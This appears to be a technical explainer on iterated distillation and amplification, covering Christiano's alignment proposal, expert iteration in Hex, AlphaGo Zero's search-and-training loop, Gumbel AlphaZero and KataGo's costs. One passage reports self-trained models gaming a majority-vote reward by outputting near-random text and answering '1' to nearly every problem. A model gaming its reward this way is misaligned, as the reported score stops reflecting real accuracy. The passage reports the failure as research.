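# Iterated distillation and amplification: how it works, why it succeeded in Go, and why coding has been harder

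## What is iterated distillation and amplification?

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a method of training an AI model in repeated rounds of two steps. In the amplification step, engineers give the model extra help, such as more computing time, many copies of itself, software tools or a human partner, so that the combined system performs better than the model alone. In the distillation step, they train a new model to produce the combined system's results without that help and with fewer resources. In the next round, the new model gets the same kind of help.

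The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that in 2017 learned the board game Go, starting from random play, and became far stronger than the best human players. AI systems have since become very strong at writing software too, but their training also used other methods, and their progress has been uneven across kinds of programming work.

Some researchers want the loop to produce a more capable model, one that plays or programs better. Others, beginning with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, want to keep a system aligned, meaning that it tries to do what people want, as it becomes more capable. The capability version relies on an external score, such as who won the game. Without such a score, the alignment version relies on human judgement about how to split up a task and combine the pieces.

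If M₀ is the starting model and Amp(M₀) is the amplified system, distillation produces M₁ = Distil(Amp(M₀)). In general, Mₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amp(Mₙ)). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, writes the AlphaGo Zero version as the sequence M₀, M₀ + search, M₁, M₁ + search, and so on. M₁ plays better than M₀ alone, but somewhat worse than M₀ with search.

Distillation keeps the number of model calls from growing exponentially with each round of amplification. Suppose that amplification calls the model 1,000 times for each answer. Amplifying the amplified system would then take a million calls, and a third layer would take a billion. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) describes such nested systems as easy to specify but requiring exponentially more computation. The distilled model, M₁, answers in one call, so amplifying it takes only 1,000 calls.

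### Basic terms

A policy is the part of a model that chooses the next action, such as a move in Go or, in coding, a command or a token (a word or piece of a word). Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, and the value function V^π(s) is the average reward that policy π collects from state s onward. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a value of 0.7 for a board position means that the policy wins from there 70% of the time.

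In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to take the actions that earned more. In imitation learning, the model learns to predict an expert's choices. Imitation tends to converge quickly because every example contains the expert's answer, but the learner ordinarily ends up no better than the expert. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, but progress is often slow and erratic because the model has to find good actions by trial and error. IDA avoids the limit of imitation by giving the learner a stronger expert to imitate in every round.

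In games, training data can come from self-play, in which a model plays against itself or earlier versions of itself. Training also requires a verifier, which is a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier may be the rules of Go, a test suite, a proof checker, a human or another model, and some verifiers make mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes an exam of 100 questions, with one try at each, and gets 40 right. Its engineers then let it try each question many times and take its most common answer, which is right on 55 questions.

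A vote can beat a single try in this way when the right answer is often the most common one but doesn't come up every time. Suppose the right answer comes up in 60% of tries on 55 of the questions, and in about 16% of tries on the other 45, where some wrong answer is more common. A single try at the exam then gets about 33 of the 55 questions right and 7 of the 45, for a total of about 40. The vote gets all of the 55 right and none of the 45.

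Now the engineers train a new model to give the majority answers in one try. It copies them imperfectly and gets 52 right, so the next round starts at 52% instead of 40%. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a 2019 explainer, describes how amplification raises a system's ability from X to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d. In this example, a is 15 points and d is 3. A round is useful only if a is greater than d.

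Progress after the first round requires that training on some questions improves the model's answers to others. If the new model had only memorised its predecessor's most common answer to each question, a second vote would return roughly the same 55 right answers, and further rounds would add little.

This happened in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which applied a method similar to the example to mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. For each problem, it sampled 64 attempts, treated the majority answer as correct, and used reinforcement learning to reward attempts that matched it. Voting and training alternated many times. The single-try accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On MATH-500, an easier set, the accuracy of its majority answer rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and its single-try accuracy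 after training also exceeded the original 66.4%. But the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions, and a Mistral model that had almost no success on AIME to begin with ended with none.

### How the loop stops

The loop stalls when amplification adds nothing. If the 52% model gives the same answer on every try, voting changes nothing and there is no gain to distil. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly what happens when models are retrained without amplification. The researchers gave language models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on the plain outputs of the one before, with no voting or selection. The traits mostly held steady or faded. In 270 runs on synthetic documents, a trait grew markedly in only 12. Traits grew reliably only when the researchers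 kept training the same model and taught it to prefer its recent answers to those of the original model. A personality trait isn't a skill, so this bears on the loop only by analogy, but it fits the arithmetic, in which repeating the loop brings no improvement when a is zero.

Some stalls persist no matter how much computation is used. Christiano calls these obstructions. An obstruction splits all possible policies into a weaker set and a stronger set, so that no amplified member of the weaker set is as good as any member of the stronger one. In Christiano's example, a person's brain contains a random yes-or-no function of strings of bits, and the only way to learn its value for a given string is to read that string to the person at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, it can never look up the value for a string longer than N bits, no matter how many rounds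 came before.

Distillation can also lose the gain from amplification. Anthony and colleagues say the speed of the loop depends on how far the expert outperforms the model that learns from it and how closely the new model approaches the expert. They cite an earlier neural network trained on 800,000 example moves from a tree search in Atari games, which still played much worse than the search. Their own network, trained on the board game Hex, did much better, winning 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Part of the improvement came from training the network on how much of the search went to each move, instead of only on the move chosen. This added about 50 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win about 57% of games against a version trained only on the chosen moves. Three more batches of data added another 120 points.

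According to Ord, distillation had reached a limit by the end of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Search still made the network much stronger, but the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting which moves the search would choose.

The remaining danger is that the amplified answers are wrong in a consistent way. In the invented exam, the vote gives the wrong answer on 45 questions, and distillation trains the new model towards every one of those errors. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer on 17,398 mathematics problems. At first its accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as with training on the true answers. It peaked after some 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while training on the true answers kept producing gains. By the end the model was writing near-random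 text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the problem, which earned the reward because identical answers always agree.

In a more extreme failure, reported in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the model came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the proportion of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so the vote is least reliable on the problems where the model has most to learn.

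It is a little surprising, then, that voting works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. A training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of problems, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out while the correct ones reinforce each other, so how much the errors have in common matters more than how many there are. In their experiments, the training step kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, but lost it when they flipped the same proportion using a rule based on response length.

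This partly reconciles the good early results with the later collapses. Wilson and colleagues examined individual training steps, and over their full run the model trained on true answers still finished ahead. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence, and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Collapse was less likely with small sets of problems, which may be why Zuo and colleagues saw steady gains on theirs. He and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that rewards from outside checks can avoid the collapse. An outside verifier doesn't reward an answer for being common, so a shared error gets no reward unless the verifier misses it too.

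### Origins

Christiano's October 2016 post started from the AI safety problem of how to define good behaviour for a system that should do better than people can. Christiano proposed defining a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, instead of defining a good policy outright. The post illustrates this with a question-answering system that can't work out on its own whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person with access to the system asks it easier questions, which are how to quantify solubility and how much salt (360 grams) and sugar (2 kilograms) dissolve in a litre of water. The person can then report that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano had earlier called this process "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification", but dropped both names as too broad.

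Anthony and colleagues developed the loop in 2017 through work on game playing, and called it expert iteration. They compared it to the way people learn a game, where slow analysis improves quick intuition and better intuition makes later analysis more effective. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce positions. A tree search, the expert, uses the apprentice's suggestions to look for better moves in those positions. A new apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves, and then guides the next, stronger search. In Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, the resulting system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, when both ran the same number of search iterations. Apprentices from late in training comfortably beat experts from earlier on, which is direct evidence that the system kept improving as the loop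 repeated.

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. DeepMind had developed the same idea independently and submitted its paper before Anthony and colleagues released theirs. Ord regards all three lines of work as separate discoveries.

The name "iterated distillation and amplification" comes from AI safety research. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher in the field, used it in a summary that introduced many readers to Christiano's scheme, and seems to have coined it with a colleague, Daniel Dewey. The name has caused some confusion. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* points out that people use it both for a particular safety agenda and for a general way of training AI. In comments on that explainer, Christiano also distinguishes the loop from self-play, noting that a later program, MuZero, used the same framework on single-player games.

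### Capability and alignment

Expert iteration needs an externally specified objective. In Go, the search prefers moves that lead to wins, and the rules define a win. This is a problem for Christiano's purpose because nobody knows how to write down a reward that captures everything people care about. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017) argues that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a well-intentioned policy think for longer might.

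*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) writes the alignment version as Amplify^H(X), which means a human H working with several copies of the model X. The human splits a question into smaller ones, the copies answer them, and the human combines the answers. X then learns to give the combined answer directly. The paper tests the scheme on small algorithmic puzzles, with a program in place of the human. The scheme has no reward function, and the goal exists only in how H divides and recombines the work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) contrasts this with expert iteration in terms of the training signal, the information a model gets about how well it is doing. Expert iteration strengthens an existing signal, while iterated amplification tries to build one from nothing.

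According to Cotra's summary, the method has demanding requirements. Both amplification and distillation must preserve alignment, and at least some people must be able to keep extending what they can do by delegating to assistants, given enough time and memory. A researcher interested only in capability can do without these conditions, but still needs a score worth maximising and a gain that survives distillation.

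The alignment version also lacks a source of stability that the Go version has. One commenter on Christiano's 2017 post observed that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random. A Go program therefore gets information about the real objective from its first game, however badly it plays. A question-answering system that consults copies of itself has no equivalent source of information, and if its early answers are poor, only the human's contribution can correct them.

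## How does AlphaGo Zero's training loop work, step by step?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

Human players usually stop while stones that both sides consider lost are still on the board, and settle the score by agreement. AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give each player a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that connects only to their stones. A short program can therefore score any final position exactly, without any agreement. One drawback, which the AI researcher Eric Jang mentions in a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview about rebuilding AlphaGo from scratch, is that programs have to play on and capture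 the lost stones, because until then the rules count them like any others.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo did not use the full loop. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes a policy network that first learned from 30 million positions in human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made each of its moves more likely if it won the game and less likely if it lost. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a given position.

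The team added tree search only for playing matches. The search made AlphaGo much stronger, but the team never trained a network to predict the moves the search chose. In IDA terms, they amplified the model once and did not distill the result.

The network that plays best without search is not always the best one to amplify. The reinforcement-learning network beat the network that imitated humans in more than 80% of their games, but the search worked better with the imitation network. The researchers guessed that this was because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

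AlphaGo Zero made search part of training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) also describes two versions in between. AlphaGo Lee ran part of the loop, retraining its value network several times on games that AlphaGo had played with search. AlphaGo Master ran the whole loop, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and used no human games.

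### One cycle of the loop

**The network.** AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The input also includes the last few positions, because Go forbids some repetitions. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v estimates the result for the player about to move, with a win counting as +1 and a loss as −1. A v of 0 means an even game, and 0.4 means a 70% chance of winning.

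**The search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). A simulation starts at the current position and follows a path of imagined moves, for both players, until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At each step along the way it takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

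- Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after playing a in position s. It starts at 0.
- P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the network's p gives to the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have already taken the move, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all legal moves b.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term is the average value the search has found for a move so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as the search visits a move more often, so in a long search the choice depends mostly on the average values.

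The network runs once on the new position. Its p gives the priors for the next moves, and its v evaluates the position. The program then "backs up" v by including it in the running average Q of every move along the path. It negates v for every other move, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

A full search of Go is impossible because a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves. The priors reduce the number of moves the search considers, and v reduces how far ahead it has to look.

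**The improved policy.** When the simulations end, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π:

π(a|s) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how sharply π favours the most visited move. With τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, the most visited move's probability approaches 1. Visit counts are steadier than the average values Q, because one lucky evaluation can give a move a high Q, but the move collects hundreds of visits only if its Q stays high.

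For the first 30 moves of each self-play game, the program adds variety by sampling moves in proportion to their visit counts (τ = 1). After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of 25%, so the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a very low prior.

The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner. For each position s in the game, the program saves s, the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.

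**The training step.** The network's weights then change so as to reduce this loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the saved data:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, πᵀ log p, is the sum of π(a) · log p(a) over all moves. With the minus sign in front, it is smallest when p equals π. The last term, with c = 0.0001, slightly penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising particular games.

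After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far, with both using the full search. The new network starts generating the self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of its 400 games. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty. The test compares the amplified players (network plus search), so a network that played better without search but guided the search worse would fail.

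### A search with three candidate moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The example sets c_puct to 1 and leaves out the noise. Every exploration bonus would be zero before the first simulation, because all the visit counts are zero, so the example adds 1 to the total visit count under the square root, as Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) do in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*. The evaluations in the "value found" column are invented, and are from the point of view of the player choosing between A, B and C.

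| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value found | New average Q for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | +0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.28 | A | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.35 | B | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | C | +0.4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.62 | C | +0.6 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.66 | C | +0.5 | 0.50 |
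| 7 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.63 | C | +0.5 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.61 | C | +0.5 | 0.50 |

The first simulation tries A, the move the network rates highest, and the resulting position looks slightly favourable. The second tries A again, goes one move deeper, and finds a strong reply for the opponent. A's average value falls below zero, so the search tries B and then C. C gets a good result, so it receives the remaining simulations.

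The visit counts are 2, 1 and 5, so with τ = 1 the search probabilities are π = (0.25, 0.125, 0.625). C now has the highest probability, whereas the network had assigned the highest probability to A. If the averages stayed the same for 1,600 simulations, C would get about 97% of the visits.

This π becomes the training target. The policy part of the loss is 1.33 at the old priors and would fall to 0.90 if the network reproduced π exactly. A training step moves p part of the way toward π, raising the probability of C and lowering those of A and B. The next time a similar position comes up, the search will start with a higher prior on C and can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow it.

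The value part of the loss is the squared difference between the network's estimate v and the game's final result. Suppose the network estimated v = 0.1 for this position. If the player goes on to win, the squared error is 0.81, and if the player loses, it is 1.21. A single result is a noisy measure of how good a position is, since a player can blunder later and lose from a good position. But the estimate that minimises the squared error over many games is the average result, so v moves towards the true average for positions of this kind.

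Even if the player loses the game, the policy target π still favours C, because π comes from the search at that position. This is a large advantage over learning only from who won, as the first AlphaGo's policy network did when it played against itself. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang gave the example of two equal players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, where one wins 51 games because of a single better move. Training on all the winner's moves mixes that one useful example with thousands of moves that teach the network nothing new. Search gives the network a separate target for every move of every game.

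### How the parts map onto amplification and distillation

The network is the model Mₙ, and the network with its 1,600 simulations is Amp(Mₙ). Training on the saved positions is the distillation step.

In practice the rounds overlap. The best network produces self-play games in batches of 25,000, while training draws on the most recent 500,000 games, so a network learns from the last 20 batches. Training also continues from the previous weights instead of starting over.

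Distillation trains the network's p to match π, the search's output, and its v to predict z, the game's result under the rules of Go. Because both sides use search in self-play, v learns to predict who wins when the amplified player plays itself. Silver and colleagues describe this process as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it.

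AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't use rollouts, which are fast games that a Go program plays to the end from a position inside the search to estimate who is ahead. Instead, each simulation stops at a new position and takes the network's v as its evaluation. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists the absence of rollouts among the program's differences from earlier versions. The 2016 AlphaGo did use them, and gave their results the same weight as the value network's estimate. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* has confused some readers on this point because it describes the amplification step as MCTS plus "using a rollout to see who wins".

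Christiano may have meant the self-play game itself, which runs to the end and has a winner. But that result is used in the distillation step. The confusion arises partly because "rollout" has a second meaning. Researchers who train language models use it for any complete attempt at a task that serves as training data, and in that sense every self-play game is a rollout.

### What the final score adds

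Search can improve the policy only if the evaluations it averages are roughly right, and those evaluations come from the network. If the network learned v only from the search's own estimates, its errors could persist indefinitely. The final score prevents this in two ways. Late in a game, some simulations reach a finished position, which the program scores by the rules instead of using the network's evaluation. Every finished game also supplies a z for each of its positions, which serves as the training target for v.

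This also explains how the loop can start with p and v both random. The search is of little use at first, but even random games have winners, and v begins to learn from them. Positions near the end are the easiest to judge, because few moves remain and the outcome is nearly settled. Once v is accurate there, the search can carry those values back to slightly earlier positions, and p begins to receive useful targets. Positions in the middle of the game are the hardest to judge, and v learns them last. Jang says about 50,000 random games on a 9 × 9 board are enough to train a fairly good value function.

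Jang also says that tree search "will fall apart" without something to ground the value estimates. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this respect than iterated amplification in general.

The score is exact, but it comes from a game between two copies of the same player. A bad move that neither copy can punish may still lead to a win, and v will then overestimate it until the loop produces a player that can punish it.

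### When search fails to improve the policy

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of policy improvement: the new policy does at least as well from every state, and better from at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. Shifting probability towards moves with higher Q values guarantees improvement if those values are correct, but not if they are only estimates.

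In the three-move example, if the search's averages of −0.2, 0 and 0.5 are correct, the old priors have an expected value of 0 and the new π about 0.26, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to 63%. But if C leads into a trap that the network can't recognise, and C's true value is −0.5, the old priors are worth −0.2 and the new π about −0.36. The search has then made the policy worse, and distillation would train the network to copy the worse policy.

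Jang describes one way this can happen in training. Programs save time by resigning games that look lost. If they resign too readily, the training data stop including the ends of games, and the network loses its ability to evaluate them. Those bad estimates then spread back through the search. The researchers switched off resignation in 10% of AlphaGo Zero's training games and used those games to ensure that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. Jang recommends also using some games played to the end as training data.

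In the same interview, Jang at first said that search gives a strictly better action for every move. When asked if this was guaranteed, Jang called it a heuristic that works in practice but can fail if the value function is bad or the search runs too few simulations.

Danihelka and colleagues use the same priors, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for moves A, B and C, to show the problem with too few simulations. Suppose A and B are worth 0 and C is worth 1. A player who follows the priors chooses C 20% of the time, so the policy is worth 0.2. With two simulations, the selection rule picks A, then B, and the search never reaches C. The player then chooses between A and B and gets 0. The visit counts also give C a training target of zero, so the network learns to avoid the only good move. Random noise in the priors would sometimes bring C into the search, but it can also make a good policy worse.

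*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) explains why long searches avoid this. The visit counts approximate the distribution that maximises the average Q minus a penalty for departing from the priors. The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations, so a short search stays close to the priors and a long one depends more on the Q values. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the solution intuitively as the distribution of visits at which every move has the same selection score. In the example above, the scores are still far apart after eight simulations, but by 1,600 they would all be close to 0.5.

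With few simulations the approximation is poor, for three reasons. First, visit counts lag behind new information. After eight simulations B has a better average than A, but A has two visits and B only one, so the training target still ranks A higher. Second, the counts are whole numbers, so eight simulations can produce probabilities only in steps of one eighth. Third, a move that the search never visits gets a probability of zero, however good it is. The full board has 362 options, so a search of 16 simulations leaves at least 346 untried.

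### Gumbel AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a later version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi. Danihelka and colleagues redesigned its search so that even a very short one improves the policy, provided the values it finds are correct. They called the result Gumbel AlphaZero, after the Gumbel probability distribution. If a program takes the logarithm of each move's prior, adds a random number drawn from this distribution, and picks the move with the highest total, it selects each move exactly as often as the policy would. The moves with the n highest totals are a random sample of n different moves.

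The search visits only those n moves and finds a value for each. It then adds a bonus to each move's total, with larger bonuses for moves with higher values, and plays the move with the highest new total.

The sample always includes the move that the policy would have played with the same random numbers, because that move had the highest total to begin with. Another move can overtake it only if it has a higher value. So the final choice is at least as good as the policy's choice for any set of random numbers, and therefore also on average.

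In the case where only C is worth anything, a sample of two moves includes C about 49% of the time. With a large enough bonus for value, the program plays C whenever the sample includes it, so its expected value is about 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the policy alone and 0 for the older rule.

When more simulations are available, the program uses sequential halving. With 200 simulations, for example, it starts with 16 sampled moves and divides the simulations equally over four phases. After each phase it drops the worse half of the remaining moves, so the strongest candidates get the most simulations.

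Gumbel AlphaZero also replaces the visit counts as the training target with the network's existing preferences, raised or lowered for each move according to its value. Moves that the search didn't visit get the average value of the current policy, which is neutral. If that average is 0.2 and the search finds that moves A and B are both worth 0, an unvisited move C is assigned the higher value of 0.2, so training makes C more likely. With visit counts as the target, C's probability would have fallen to zero.

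Danihelka and colleagues tested the changes mainly in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns the rules of a game from experience. On a 9 × 9 board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded the original. The older search already worked well with many simulations, so the redesign matters most when computation is scarce or there are many possible moves.

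The guarantee still depends on correct values. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups as conditions. Oren and colleagues partly address this problem by making the policy react less to uncertain estimates. Their method multiplies each move's estimated advantage, meaning how much better it seems than the policy's average, by a fraction that falls as the uncertainty rises. If the likely error is as large as the usual differences between moves, the fraction is one half. Adding the method to Gumbel AlphaZero improved its overall results in tests on 9 × 9 Go and chess.

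But the method assumes that the errors average out to zero. If the value function consistently overrates one kind of position, as with the trap behind move C, reducing every estimate still leaves those positions overrated. AlphaGo Zero corrects such errors when it reaches those positions in play and loses the games.

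## What did the loop achieve in Go, and which features of the game made that possible?

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from random weights, once for about three days and once for about 40. Silver and colleagues compared the resulting programs with three earlier versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

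### Results in Go

In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time per player, and AlphaGo Zero won them all. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The 40-day run used a network about twice as deep, and the resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The team also held a tournament at five seconds per move, which gave these Elo ratings:

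| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games. Ord puts the world's best human players in the low 3,000s on this scale.

AlphaGo Zero was therefore far beyond human players only when it searched. With just a single pass through the distilled network for each move, it still played at roughly the level of a human professional and came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs.

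The gap between the network and the full program is 2,130 points. Taken literally, this means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Part of the gap comes from the program's longer search in the tournament rather than from distillation. The program searched for five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as the 0.4-second searches that produced its training targets, so the network never had the five-second player's choices to learn from. The published ratings don't show how much of the gap this explains.

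The 100–0 score also reflects AlphaGo Zero's better network design, as well as the loop. To isolate the effect of the design, the researchers trained four network designs on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network, whose shortcut connections make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600. Both gains are large compared with the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

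A comparison with training on human games gives better evidence that the loop works. The team trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-play network did after three days of training (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-play program was beating it within the first 24 hours.

The program also learned in an unusual order. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it seemed to grasp which groups of stones could survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play, then began to prefer previously unknown variations. But it was late to understand ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the board and are among the first things human players learn.

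### How many rounds did it take?

The 40-day run generated 29 million self-play games, which at 25,000 games per batch makes 1,160 rounds of the loop. Ord calculates 1,960 rounds from 4.9 million games, but the AlphaGo Zero paper gives that game count for the three-day run, and it would make only 196 rounds.

Even the corrected numbers are only a guide to how often the loop repeated. A new network took over self-play only if it passed the 55% test, so at least some of the batches probably came from the same network as the batch before. The three-day run had 700,000 training steps and produced a candidate every 1,000 steps, or about 700 in total. The longer run produced about 3,100. The paper doesn't report how many candidates passed.

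### Chess, shogi and Hex

AlphaZero used essentially the same loop for chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, reports that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, even though it did not use the symmetry of the board. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get extra training examples.

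In a 100-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish evaluated 70 million. AlphaZero made up for this by selecting positions more carefully and evaluating them better.

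MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, did not use the game's rules inside its search. One network turned the current position into a list of numbers, and a second predicted how those numbers would change after each possible move. The search used these predictions instead of real board positions. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and also learned to play dozens of Atari video games.

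The loop doesn't need DeepMind's resources to work on a smaller game. Anthony and colleagues' Hex program beat a former champion program using a desktop-class processor and one graphics card. Its search took 0.3 seconds for 10,000 iterations, compared with 0.2 seconds for its opponent, so the result would have been somewhat closer if both had had equal time.

### Hardware and cost

Silver and colleagues don't say how many machines generated AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. At 150 moves per game, 4.9 million games require 735 million searches. At 0.4 seconds each, those searches would take one machine about nine years, so finishing in three days would require over 1,100 machines. If each had four TPUs, like the machine that played the matches, the total is about 37 TPU-years.

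By comparison, training the network took 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers over the same three days. Almost all of the computation went into amplification rather than distillation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel put AlphaGo Zero's training at 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than for any other AI model of its time.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reduced the computation required about fiftyfold. The open-source program, KataGo, also started from random play and used no human games. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

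| Training run | Hardware for self-play | Time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, shorter run | about 4,500 TPUs (estimate above) | 3 days | about 37 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | several days | about 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13–14 days | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, first main run | about 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | about 1.4 GPU-years |

The fiftyfold reduction in computation is relative to ELF OpenGo, which used the same type of GPU. The comparison with DeepMind's programs is less exact because a TPU-year and a GPU-year are different amounts of computation.

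KataGo generated 4.2 million games, nearly as many as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, but used much less computation on each. Wu noticed that the value function and the policy need different kinds of data. Each game gives the value function only one result, however long its searches are, so the value function benefits from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, because a short search usually picks the move the network already rates highest. KataGo therefore ran a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. With the initial settings of 600 simulations for a full search and 100 for a quick one, this averages 225 per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

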